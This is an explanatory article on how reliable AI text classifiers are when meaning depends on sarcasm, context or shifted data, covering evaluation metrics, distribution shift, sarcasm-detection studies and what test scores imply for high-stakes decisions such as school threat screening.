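# How reliable AI classifiers are on sarcasm, context-dependent meaning and unfamiliar data, and what their test scores say about costly decisions

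## What does a classifier do, and what can change between its test and its use?

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, usually based on a numerical score. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, social media companies use them to find abuse, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients are at risk. Guardrail models, a newer kind of classifier, check users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies for harmful content. Developers usually judge a classifier by its error rate on a test set, a fixed collection of examples to which people have already given a label, the category they judged correct.

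That error rate describes the test set, but a school or hospital wants to know how the classifier will do on next month's messages or patients, and how much harm its mistakes will cause. This leaves three questions. Why do classifiers fail when meaning depends on tone, speaker or setting? How can we measure those failures when the data in use differ from the test data? And how well does an error rate on a benchmark, a test set that many developers share, predict reliability when one mistake can make someone lose an account, a school place or medical care?

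### From a message to an action

Suppose a pupil types into a school's chat system, "Great, another Monday. Somebody please burn this school down." The school uses a classifier that labels messages as either "threat" or "harmless". The message and the numbers given for it below are invented.

The software first cuts the text into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. A model then uses a set of weights to combine these lists into a single number, say 1.6. In training, the developers ran many labelled messages through the model and adjusted these weights until threats tended to get high numbers and everything else low ones. Finally, the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so 1.6 becomes 0.83. Whether 0.83 means an 83% chance that the message is a threat depends on the classifier's calibration, which is how closely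 its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy.

Before the score can affect the pupil, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software acts. For the same words and the same score, the software locks the pupil's account and alerts the head teacher if the threshold is 0.7, but does nothing if it is 0.9.

Now suppose that the vendor had tested the classifier, with the threshold at 0.7, on 1,000 messages, of which 100 carried the label "threat":

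| | Label: threat | Label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) |
| Classifier lets it pass | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) |

The classifier made 65 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, an error rate of 6.5%. This lumps together 45 messages that brought suspicion on someone for nothing and 20 threats that nobody looked at. Other measures pull the two apart:

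- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of real threats that it flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real threats: 80 of 125, or 64%.
- The F-score combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, by the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is 0.71.

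A low error rate can be misleading. A program that never flagged anything would have an error rate of 10% on this test, not much worse than 6.5%, but would catch no threats. Its F-score would be zero, because its recall is zero. For the classifier in the table, the F-score is 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 45 + 20). But this formula leaves out the 855 harmless messages that passed correctly, and it gives false alarms and misses equal weight, even though one may be far worse than the other.

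All of these figures also depend on the threshold, as Saylor University's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* states at the start of its definitions. If the school lowers the threshold to 0.5, the classifier might catch 90 of the threats and flag 135 of the harmless messages. Recall would then rise to 90% and the false positive rate would triple to 15%, while precision would drop to 40% and the F-score to 0.55. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the classifier screens.

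### What is said and what is meant

The table depends on the assumption that every message has a correct label. The words of the Monday message alone don't determine one, and the standard account of why comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), he distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion, and he held that speaker's meaning depends entirely on the speaker's intentions. The entry's example is "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". Literally, this means that he has no conviction so far, but in many settings a listener would gather that he has committed a crime and that a conviction is coming. Grice called this kind of suggestion, which hearers work out from how someone said something, conversational implicature.

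Hearers can work out what a speaker implies because they assume that the speaker is cooperating by trying to say what is true and relevant, clearly and with enough information. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says that she is low on gas, and her passenger replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the driver infers that the passenger believes it is open. The passenger can cancel that inference without contradicting himself by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

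The Monday message works similarly. "Great" literally expresses pleasure, which few pupils feel on a Monday morning, so a friend takes it as a complaint. The next sentence is grammatically a request for arson, but a friend who assumes the writer doesn't want a fire takes it as a stronger complaint. If the writer adds "I'm serious, tonight", that reading no longer fits, although the original words haven't changed. Pragmatic ambiguity is uncertainty about what a speaker means that the literal words do not settle.

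Grice's account has conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had in mind cases in which the parties communicate to achieve a shared goal and know that they do. The pupil's friends are in that position. The classifier on the school's server receives the sentence, but it isn't part of the conversation or the friendship that makes the sentence easy to interpret. A human stranger who came across the message would also struggle to interpret it, and would want to know who wrote it and to whom, what came just before it, whether pupils at this school joke about burning the place down every week, whether this pupil has made threats before or has recently fallen out with a teacher, and whether the others in the chat laughed or took fright. Some of this is in the chat log, and the school could feed it to the classifier along with the message, but some exists only in the memories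 of the people involved.

There is also no set procedure for getting from such facts to a verdict. Some of Grice's critics object that his principles are not detailed enough to explain many of the inferences that hearers draw. A developer therefore cannot program them in and relies on labelled examples instead, so it matters where those examples come from.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A classifier is trained on examples from a particular place and time, then used in a different setting. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of input X (here, the words of a message) and label Y occurs. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift, or distribution shift, as any difference between this joint distribution in training and in later use. They wrote the paper because researchers used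 terms inconsistently. "Covariate shift", for example, had been given incompatible definitions, and one of the unusual definitions came from an earlier paper by Nitesh Chawla, a co-author of the 2012 paper.

The joint distribution of words X and labels Y factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(Y|X)P(X) = P(X|Y)P(Y), where P(Y|X) is the probability of a label given the words. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that models what students have learned, sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

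In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the vendor trained the threat classifier on public posts by adults, but the school's pupils often write in slang and emoji that were rare in those posts. Any given message would deserve the same label in both places, but the mix of messages is different.

In *label shift*, the class frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y), the way threats and harmless messages are worded, stays the same. Developers often collect rare cases on purpose, so threats might make up half of a training set but only one in many thousands of messages in a school chat. The right score for a given message is then lower in the chat than in training, because by Bayes' rule P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X). Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with two overlapping classes that are equally common in training but split 80 to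 20 in use. The best cut-off moves from the midpoint towards the rarer class, and a classifier that keeps the old cut-off makes avoidable mistakes. Label shift is comparatively easy to correct because only the frequencies change. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, cites a method that estimates the new frequencies from the classifier's own outputs, without new labels.

In *concept shift*, the right label for the same input, P(Y|X), changes; the strict definition adds that P(X) stays the same. Suppose that after a fire in the chemistry block, the school rules that any message about burning the building counts as a threat. The Monday message, which was harmless in September, is then a threat in October. Since a classifier tries to estimate P(Y|X), this kind of change can make anything it has learned wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept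 shift the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. Somebody has to give the model information about the change, possibly through new labelled examples.

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same three headings to sort distribution shifts in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots run on. It warns that these models too can make unacceptable errors when the data shift.

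It is less clear how often the three forms occur separately. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case in which P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, because they considered it rarer than the others and, at the time, impossible to solve. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) write in *Drift Happens*, a study of how models decay as data age, that the three forms rarely occur in isolation. The more recent view is surely closer to the truth for something like a school chat, because a new school year brings new slang, new jokes and a new rate of real trouble at once.

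### Why missing context looks like concept shift

The October rule changed what counts as a threat. P(Y|X) can also change when nobody touches the rules, because the input leaves something out.

Let C stand for the context of the Monday message, and give it two values: banter among friends, or a pupil in open conflict with the school. Suppose that the message is a real threat 1% of the time in banter and 40% of the time in a conflict. A classifier whose only input is the words x cannot separate the two cases. The best it can do is to average over them:

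P(threat | x) = Σ P(threat | x, c) × P(c | x), summed over the contexts c.

If 95% of such messages in the training data were banter, the right score for the words is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 3%. Suppose the school then runs the classifier only on messages that other pupils have reported to staff, and half of those come from a conflict. The right score for the same words becomes 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 20%. The mix of contexts has changed, although the message is as dangerous as before within each context. From the words alone, this can't be distinguished from a change in how dangerous the message is.

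*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves this in general. Even if the label always depends in the same way on all of its causes together, P(Y|X) can change when the distribution of an unobserved cause changes. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) adds that when a hidden variable influences both the input and the label, a change in its distribution can cause covariate, label and concept shift at once, which would explain why the three so seldom occur alone. In the paper's example, a model that uses household data to predict who receives food stamps predicts less well in another state, because each state has its own eligibility rules.

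The idea predates present-day language models. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, observe that "mild weather" means different things in Siberia and Central Africa. They designed algorithms that keep a window of recent examples, drop old ones when the context seems to have changed, and store earlier rules in case an old context returns. However, they assume that the correct answer arrives immediately after each classification. A school seldom gets the answer that quickly, and if it ignores the Monday message and no fire follows, it still does not know what the pupil meant.

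A new rule and missing context both lead to scores that no longer fit the labels, but they need different fixes. After a change of rule, the classifier needs new labels. When context is missing, new labels for the bare words only replace one average with another, so that every pupil who writes the sentence, joking or not, now gets a score of 20% instead of 3%. Adding the context, or some clue to it, to the input does help. Reddy and colleagues report that such stand-ins for the hidden variable improve predictions on data from new settings.

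Some kinds of text classification are probably more exposed to changes in P(Y|X) than others. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes these changes as typical of tables of data, where important columns are often missing, and changes in P(X) as dominant in work on images and language. It says this is true of images because people label them consistently, which is plausible, since a photograph of a cat contains everything needed to identify the cat. Many text tasks are similar, such as sorting news stories into sport and politics. A possible threat in a chat is more like a table row with its most important column missing, because the message alone may not show whether the threat is serious.

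### What makes a decision high-stakes

A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does severe harm, one kind of error is worse than the other, and the result is hard to reverse. A spam filter's decisions usually meet only the second condition, so they are not high-stakes. Losing a job offer is worse than seeing one more advertisement, but most of the filter's errors are trivial, and the recipient can retrieve the message from the spam folder.

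When one kind of error is worse than the other, the usual advice is to choose the measure that tracks the worse one. In its machine learning course, Google recommends recall when false negatives are more harmful than false positives. *From Probabilities to Classification*, a chapter in Data 100's data science textbook, applies this to tumours. Missing a malignant tumour is the error to avoid, while calling a benign one malignant matters less because a pathologist will still take a closer look. Without that check, if the classifier's output led straight to surgery, the same false positive would cause severe and irreversible harm, even though the error rate would be unchanged.

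The stakes therefore depend on the decision and its circumstances, not on the classifier itself. If the Monday message goes to a counsellor who knows the pupil, a false positive leads to an awkward conversation. If it triggers an automatic suspension and a call to the police, the pupil may miss weeks of school and acquire a lasting record. In the rare case where the pupil meant it, a false negative could lead to deaths. Advice to favour recall or precision is little help when both errors can be grave. To set the threshold, the school would first have to put a figure on the harm from each error, called its misclassification cost.

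The size of a shift also isn't a reliable guide to how much harm it will do. *DriftGuard* makes this point about content moderation, where a small rise in abuse aimed at people's identity can matter a great deal even though comments overall have barely changed. In the school's case, a shift as small as one pupil no longer joking would matter.

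## Why do classifiers misread sarcasm, and does training on one kind help with another?

Sarcastic people mean something different from what their words literally say, often to express contempt or criticism. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to share sarcastic tweets they had written and to explain each one. One user had thanked a writer "for being so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh and added, "You did not disappoint!" The user explained that the writer had berated them at the signing over a supposed lie about flying to Singapore straight afterwards.

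A classifier given only the tweet will probably take it as praise. "Thank", "entertaining" and "did not disappoint" mostly appear in sincere compliments, so training gives them weights that push the score towards "sincere". The tweet is sarcastic because this praise clashes with what happened at the signing. Some early programs looked for such a clash within the text, for example a positive verb in a negative context. That can work for a sentence like "I love queueing in the rain", which contains both the praise and the reason to doubt it, but the Edinburgh tweet contains only the praise.

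Training fits a classifier to the labels even when the text doesn't contain the real reason for a label. The classifier then relies on whatever else accompanies sarcasm in that collection of texts, such as swear words or a favourite topic. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The shortcut works just as well on test examples from the same collection, so it can produce a good test score, but it fails where people are sarcastic in a different way.

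*Commander-GPT* (2025), a paper on detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, has examples of both problems. The post "the pa welcome center is hopping today" is sarcastic because welcome centers are usually quiet, but one method in the comparison, which prompts a language model to reason step by step, classified it as sincere. Another method tended to treat hashtags as a sign of sarcasm.

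A lot of sarcasm contains no praise to reverse, so a rule that positive words mean the opposite wouldn't solve this. Oprea and Magdy had a linguist sort their 777 sarcastic tweets into types. Only 324 were sarcasm in the narrow sense of contradicting the facts to criticise someone. Another 245 contradicted the facts without an obvious target, and the rest were satire, overstatement, understatement and rhetorical questions, such as one asking a company whether all its drivers take a course in tailgating.

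### Hashtags, annotators and authors

Developers can easily collect thousands of labelled examples from people who tag their own posts, with "#sarcasm" on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit. These tags are imperfect evidence of what the writers meant, even though the writers add them themselves. Someone who writes "#sarcasm annoys me!" is using the tag to name a topic. Writers may also add a tag mainly when readers would otherwise miss the joke, which would make the tagged posts an unusual sample. Posts without a tag can also be sarcastic, as in the iSarcasm dataset, where none of the tweets contains any of the usual tags.

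The main alternative is to show posts to outside annotators. Oprea and Magdy compared the two methods on an older dataset. Its creators had collected tweets with and without the tags, removed the tags and asked annotators whether each tweet was sarcastic. Of the 831 tagged tweets that were still online, the annotators had judged 58% not sarcastic. Either many of the tags didn't mark sarcasm or the annotators missed a lot of it without the tags, and the comparison can't show which.

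Asking people about their own tweets avoids this problem. Each participant in Oprea and Magdy's survey linked to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had written, explained why the first was sarcastic, and rewrote it to say the same thing sincerely. The tweets had to be at least 48 hours old so that nobody could write one for the survey. Three outside annotators then labelled each of the 459 tweets in the test set, and the majority label counted. To reduce cultural differences, Oprea and Magdy chose annotators of the same gender and from the same country. Even so, agreement between any two of them was only 0.36 to 0.39 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

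The authors had meant 87 of the 459 tweets sarcastically. The annotators recognised 61 and missed 26, and they also labelled 50 sincere tweets as sarcastic. This gives a precision of 55%, a recall of 70% and an F-score of 0.616. The annotators agreed with the authors on 83% of the tweets, only slightly more than the 81% they would have reached by answering "not sarcastic" every time.

The classifiers did much worse on iSarcasm than on earlier datasets. Oprea and Magdy implemented seven models, including those with the best published results on the earlier datasets. The best F-score on iSarcasm was 0.364, from a model that had reached 0.874 on tweets labeled by hashtag. That is only slightly above the 0.32 that a program would get by calling every tweet sarcastic. Part of the drop comes from sarcasm being rarer in iSarcasm than in some of the older datasets, which lowers precision. But rarity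 can't explain the whole drop, because another model scored 0.286 on iSarcasm after scoring 0.788 on Reddit comments with a similar share of sarcasm, about a fifth.

A stranger reading one tweet lacks the same facts as a classifier, and people are not always better at detecting sarcasm. In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues later compared people with trained models on author-labelled sarcasm in English and Arabic. Individuals did about as well as the best models or slightly worse, and people did better only when the researchers took a majority vote. The human score on iSarcasm was also a majority vote, so the two results are consistent.

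The label a developer should choose depends on what the classifier is for. Oprea and Magdy suggest that the author's intention matters for finding out people's opinions, and that the interpretations of different audiences matter for detecting hate speech. A school that screens for threats has reason to care about both, since a pupil who was joking may still have frightened somebody. But if the school's vendor trains on outsiders' labels, the classifier learns to predict how outsiders interpret a message, and a high test score means it does this well but doesn't measure how often the outsiders were right about what the pupil meant.

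### From one collection of sarcasm to another

If classifiers mostly learn the habits of one collection, they should do badly on others. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, tested this on four datasets:

- *MUStARD* has 690 scenes from television series such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Two annotators labelled each scene and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.23 for most of the scenes.
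- *Sarcasm Corpus V2* has 9,386 posts from online debates on subjects such as abortion and gun control. Nine annotators labelled each post.
- *iSarcasmEval* has 3,801 tweets, of which 1,067 are sarcastic according to their authors. It has no outside labels and no context.
- The *Conversational Sarcasm Corpus* (CSC), which Jang and Frassinelli built themselves, has 7,040 replies to invented situations. In one, a friend called Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday although you don't own a plant, and a participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."

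For CSC, 188 people wrote replies without knowing that the study was about sarcasm. They then rated how sarcastic each of their replies was, and afterwards other people rated the same replies. CSC is the only one of the four with both author and outside labels, so it allows a comparison of the two kinds of label on the same texts.

Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on each dataset. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on a large amount of text and training it further on labelled examples of one task. These models are small by present standards but still common in text classification. For CSC and MUStARD, Jang and Frassinelli trained one version on the reply alone and another on the reply with its context. They balanced the datasets so that half the examples were sarcastic, and averaged each score over 20 training runs.

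Each table cell shows the F-score on unseen examples from the training dataset, followed by the range of F-scores on the other datasets.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC, author labels, with context | 0.68; 0.42–0.56 | 0.68; 0.48–0.59 | 0.67; 0.44–0.57 |
| CSC, outside labels, with context | 0.73; 0.51–0.57 | 0.72; 0.54–0.57 | 0.72; 0.52–0.56 |
| CSC, author labels, reply only | 0.67; 0.39–0.58 | 0.66; 0.42–0.56 | 0.65; 0.48–0.56 |
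| CSC, outside labels, reply only | 0.70; 0.46–0.56 | 0.70; 0.51–0.57 | 0.69; 0.50–0.55 |
| MUStARD, with context | 0.63; 0.39–0.51 | 0.44; 0.35–0.39 | 0.44; 0.37–0.45 |
| MUStARD, reply only | 0.63; 0.40–0.53 | 0.44; 0.35–0.41 | 0.43; 0.35–0.43 |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 | 0.77; 0.39–0.46 | 0.80; 0.39–0.54 | 0.78; 0.37–0.53 |
| iSarcasmEval | 0.59; 0.44–0.59 | 0.42; 0.35–0.44 | 0.41; 0.34–0.50 |

The best score in the table is the 0.80 that RoBERTa reached on Sarcasm Corpus V2. On every other dataset, the same model scored between 0.39 and 0.54. Since half of the examples are sarcastic, flipping a coin would give an F-score of about 0.5, so most of the scores outside the home dataset are no better than a coin's. (A score below 0.5 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing, because a cautious model that flags few texts, but mostly the right ones, can also get a low F-score.)

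Some of the low scores probably result from too little training rather than from sarcasm itself. RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored only 0.41 to 0.44 on MUStARD and iSarcasmEval even after fine-tuning on those datasets, while BERT, an older model, scored 0.63 and 0.59 on the same data. Jang and Frassinelli went through the training examples twice, 64 at a time. For MUStARD, with about 440 training scenes, this meant around 14 weight updates, compared with nearly 190 for Sarcasm Corpus V2. If a model hasn't learned the dataset it was trained on, testing it on another dataset can't show whether training on one kind of sarcasm helps with another.

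The main result doesn't depend on those rows. In the remaining ones, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.80 on the dataset they were trained on and between 0.37 and 0.59 on others. The only model that scored as well on another dataset was BERT trained on iSarcasmEval, which scored 0.59 both there and on Sarcasm Corpus V2. Models trained on CSC generally did best on other datasets, scoring 0.53 to 0.59 on MUStARD, although CSC was not the largest training set and its models did not have the highest score on their own dataset. Jang and Frassinelli attribute this to how they collected CSC. They may be right, but these scores are only slightly better than chance, and they were reported by the people who built the dataset.

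The comparison of labels is cleaner. On CSC, every model predicted outside labels better than author labels, by 0.03 to 0.05. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that a language model, like an observer, has to infer the speaker's motives from external cues. This seems right, since the outside raters and a model trained with context had only the situation and the reply, while the author also knew their own intent.

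Adding the situation to the reply improved scores surprisingly little, by 0.01 to 0.03 on CSC and hardly at all on MUStARD. Jang and Frassinelli warn that this may reflect how they attached the context or how briefly they trained the classifiers. The few preceding lines of dialogue in MUStARD also often leave out what a viewer would need to recognize sarcasm, which may be in an earlier episode or an actor's facial expression.

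### Cues that belong to one collection

To see what BERT had learned, Jang and Frassinelli compared the sarcastic texts it caught only when trained on the dataset they came from with those it caught only when trained on other datasets. They counted words from 17 categories, such as anger, family and agreement. In Sarcasm Corpus V2, the first group had more angry words, swear words and online slang. In MUStARD, it had more words about family and achievement, possibly because the characters in *The Big Bang Theory* often talk about success. In CSC, it had more words of agreement and more religious words, mostly from exclamations such as "oh my god".

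None of this makes a remark sarcastic. A character in a sitcom can talk sincerely about a prize, and people who swear in online debates usually mean what they say. The analysis covers only BERT, and because it looks for patterns after the fact, it doesn't prove the model relied on these words. But it fits the scores, because a model that had learned to connect sarcasm with anger would do well on an argument about gun control and badly on a friendly joke about a watering can.

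Text written by language models may offer an even easier shortcut. Developers have started to generate examples of sarcasm because human ones are expensive to label. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models reached near-perfect accuracy on such synthetic data but did no better than random guessing on sarcasm produced by people. To find out why, they examined the models' internal states and intervened on them. Their explanation is that generated text is statistically more predictable than human text, and that the models relied on this difference and missed the cues that mark irony.

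This failure is more extreme than the one in Jang and Frassinelli's table, where the best models lost perhaps a third of their score. If the training and test examples both come from a generator, the shortcut also works on the test, and the developer has no warning until the classifier is used on real people's messages. A vendor that reported 99% accuracy on synthetic school chats would give the school no reason to expect the classifier to recognise its pupils' jokes.

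### Large language models and the tendency to see sarcasm everywhere

The models in Jang and Frassinelli's experiment need labelled examples of sarcasm, but large language models can attempt the task zero-shot, with an instruction but no examples. This might avoid the shortcuts of any single dataset. *SarcasmBench* (2024) compared several language models and ways of prompting them on six datasets, and concluded that they still needed significant work to understand human sarcasm. The models it tested are now old.

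Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, compared zero-shot and fine-tuned models on political comments from Reddit, half of them sarcastic. The best zero-shot GPT-4 model had an accuracy of 0.70 and an F-score of 0.75. Llama-2-13b, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on such comments, reached 0.83 on both measures, which they describe as comparable to average human performance.

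We can also use these figures to work out what kind of mistakes the models made. GPT-4's accuracy of 0.70 on 100 comments means it made 30 errors. Its F-score of 0.75 then means it caught about 45 of the 50 sarcastic comments, since 2 × 45 / (2 × 45 + 30) = 0.75. It therefore missed only about 5 sarcastic comments but labeled about 25 of the 50 sincere ones as sarcastic. The same calculation for the fine-tuned Llama gives 8 or 9 errors of each kind. Fine-tuning mostly reduced the number of sincere comments labeled as sarcastic.

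This bias doesn't seem to be limited to GPT-4. *CHARM* (Schuller, 2026) reports that zero-shot language models systematically over-predict sarcasm "across the entire capability spectrum", which would mean that greater capability alone doesn't remove the bias. It would be dangerous in a guardrail or a threat filter. If a school's system treats messages that look like jokes as harmless, a model that labels half of all sincere statements as sarcastic would let many sincere threats through.

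Most of this work is on English, and sarcasm depends on what a particular community finds absurd or too obvious to say. Researchers can use *BESSTIE*, a dataset of Australian and Indian English, to test for sarcasm whose point may depend on the country. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) tested models on Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. They compared four large language models (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4) with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned. DistilBERT had the highest accuracy, at 84%, even when the larger models were given a few examples in their prompts. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports a similar result for Indonesian, with fine-tuned models outperforming zero-shot ones.

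### When the classifier can hear the speaker

Text leaves out tone of voice, and people can recognise sarcasm from tone alone, sometimes before they hear the word that carries it. But sarcasm has no single tone. Sarcastic remarks tend to last longer in many languages, while studies disagree on whether English speakers raise or lower their pitch.

In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two open models that accept both text and sound, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, on English sitcom clips and Mandarin stand-up comedy clips. About half of the clips in each language were sarcastic. They gave the models a transcript alone, sound alone, or both. They also made versions of the sound without frequencies above 300 hertz, which keep the melody and rhythm of a voice but make the words unintelligible.

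Qwen3-Omni found more of the sarcasm when it was given sound as well as the transcript, but it also produced more false positives. In English, false positives rose by 9.8% of all clips and misses fell by 7.5%. In Mandarin, false positives rose by 8.6% and misses fell by 9.7%. The paper's abstract reports no improvement in true positives, which doesn't match these figures. The older Qwen model showed a similar increase in false positives in Mandarin and almost no change in English.

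The English result for Qwen3-Omni shows how an F-score can mislead. Adding sound raised the F-score by 2.7 points, although the model made about two more mistakes per 100 clips. The F-score leaves out true negatives, so the extra sarcasm the model caught raised it more than the extra false alarms lowered it. The false positive rate, which is measured only on the sincere half of the clips, rose by almost 20 percentage points.

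Chen and colleagues then measured 66 properties of the recordings to find out what caused the false alarms. In the English clips, real sarcasm tended to be louder, longer and lower in pitch, but the sincere remarks that the models labelled sarcastic had a higher pitch and more pauses. In Mandarin, real sarcasm had a more complex melody and a longer total pause time, but the models responded to a higher average pitch and irregular pauses. In both languages, the models seemed to label speech sarcastic when it fit a stereotype of an expressive voice.

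A correlation like this could be accidental, so the researchers changed the recordings. They took sincere clips that the models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by 8.8% and lengthened some of the pauses. The models then labelled 34% to 61% of the English clips and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin ones as sarcastic. When the researchers made the opposite changes to sincere clips that the models had wrongly labelled sarcastic, the models classified 30% to 56% of them correctly.

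A weakness of this test is that it assumes a sincere remark still sounds sincere after the change. The researchers checked the altered clips for audio quality and intelligibility, not whether they still sounded sincere. They cite earlier work in which English listeners rated speech as more sarcastic when it had a longer duration and a modified pitch. Some of the models' new "errors" may therefore be judgements that a human listener would share, but this doesn't explain the false alarms on the original recordings.

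Qwen3-Omni's written explanations suggest how these false positives came about. In one, the model described a "high-pitched, drawn-out tone" and a "clear contradiction between words and tone". A written explanation isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but this one fits the finding that adding a transcript to the audio also increased false positives. The model correctly associated sarcasm with a clash between words and tone, but it found clashes where there were none, because many people sound lively while saying something literal.

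The same changes to pitch and pauses also fooled Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a commercial model from Google, but less often, in 5% to 17% of cases. On the original English clips, adding sound to the transcript increased Gemini's false positives by 13 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash Preview is the newest commercial model in any of these sarcasm experiments, but stronger ones have come out since and may do better.

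Sound can still help models detect sarcasm. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared text, sound and video on English and Chinese clips. Sound gave the best results of any single channel, and combining it with text did better still. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, because Li and colleagues measured overall performance, while Chen and colleagues examined the remaining mistakes. Both papers used performances written for an audience, and a comedian has a reason to make sarcasm audible that a tired pupil doesn't.

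### What helps

In *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection*, Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli (2024) showed replies to people and to language models after a long context, a short one or none. Both groups generally benefited from some context. People gained nothing more from the long context than from the short one, and neither did language models on replies whose sarcasm people easily agreed on. So the amount of text matters less than whether it contains the relevant fact. For the Edinburgh tweet, one sentence about the quarrel would be enough, while a hundred of the user's older tweets might not help at all.

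Prompting a model to reason in steps requires no new data. Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, question whether it suits the task, since many researchers regard human understanding of sarcasm as intuitive and holistic. The welcome centre example supports their doubt, because the model reasoned in steps and still got it wrong. But more specialised instructions, modelled on how people work out implied meanings, improved the results of two open models, Gemma and Llama, on explaining sarcasm in Australian, Indian and American English.

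But a model can only reason from facts that are in its input or that it learned in training. It may well have learned that welcome centres are quiet, so a better prompt could help it use that fact. A better prompt can't tell it what a writer said to one reader at a signing. Iskandardinata, Christian and Suhartono (2025), in *Context-Aware Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting for Sarcasm Detection*, try to combine the two remedies by adding context to the prompt, because models are unreliable on words that need background knowledge. This should help with slang and cultural references, which somebody has usually explained somewhere, but not with a private event that nobody wrote down.

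Another option is to train on several kinds of sarcasm at once. When Jang and Frassinelli fine-tuned BERT on all of their datasets together, its average F-score was 0.71. They count this as a failure because BERT had scored higher on Sarcasm Corpus V2 and on the outside-labelled version of CSC after training on each alone. That is a harsh standard, since those were its two best datasets. After training on a single dataset, BERT never scored more than 0.59 on any of the others, so pooling looks like a clear improvement for someone who needs one classifier for all four kinds of sarcasm. Whether the pooled model would work on a fifth kind is less clear, and testing that would require leaving one dataset out of the training.

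The strongest results come from fine-tuning on the kind of sarcasm that the classifier will meet, as with the Reddit comments and Hinglish. But the survey of subjective language describes a study of text about the nuclear industry in which models specialised only in the topic struggled with sarcasm, while general ones did better. Majumder and Sen needed very little data, and they used text generated by a language model for part of the fine-tuning. Given Mahato and colleagues' result, a developer who fine-tunes on generated text should at least make sure that people wrote the test sentences.

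Fine-tuning makes the classifier good at one kind of sarcasm, and it may need repeating when the jokes change. It also requires trustworthy labels from the place where the classifier will be used. The people who explained their tweets to Oprea and Magdy risked nothing by telling the truth. In a school, outside annotators would lack the context to understand many messages, and a pupil who has to explain a remark about burning the building down has a strong reason to call it a joke.

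## When should the same words get different labels?

Sarcasm is only one reason the same words can deserve different labels. A newspaper may print a racist sentence to condemn it, a gay man may greet his friends with a word that would be an insult from a stranger, and a chess fan may cheer White's brutal attack on Black. Labels in such cases are context-dependent, meaning they change with the speaker, audience, setting or purpose.

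Classifiers sometimes mislabel a message that contains the deciding fact because they give too much weight to an alarming word. In other cases, the input doesn't include that fact. Fixing an error requires knowing which cause is responsible, since better training can help a classifier recognize a quotation but can't supply missing information, such as who is speaking.

### Quoting abuse to condemn it

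Someone who writes "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" repeats an insult without insulting anyone. Philosophers call this mentioning words rather than using them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. The label depends on the writer's attitude to the quoted words, and in the first example the phrase "deeply hurtful" makes that attitude clear.

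A classifier can fail on almost every sentence like this and still get a decent test score if the test set contains few of them. To expose such weaknesses, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* from functional tests, an idea borrowed from software engineering. In *HateCheck*, each test is a set of short examples that all check one ability. They chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate. One interviewee complained that the system flags quotations even when people are quoting someone to call that person out.

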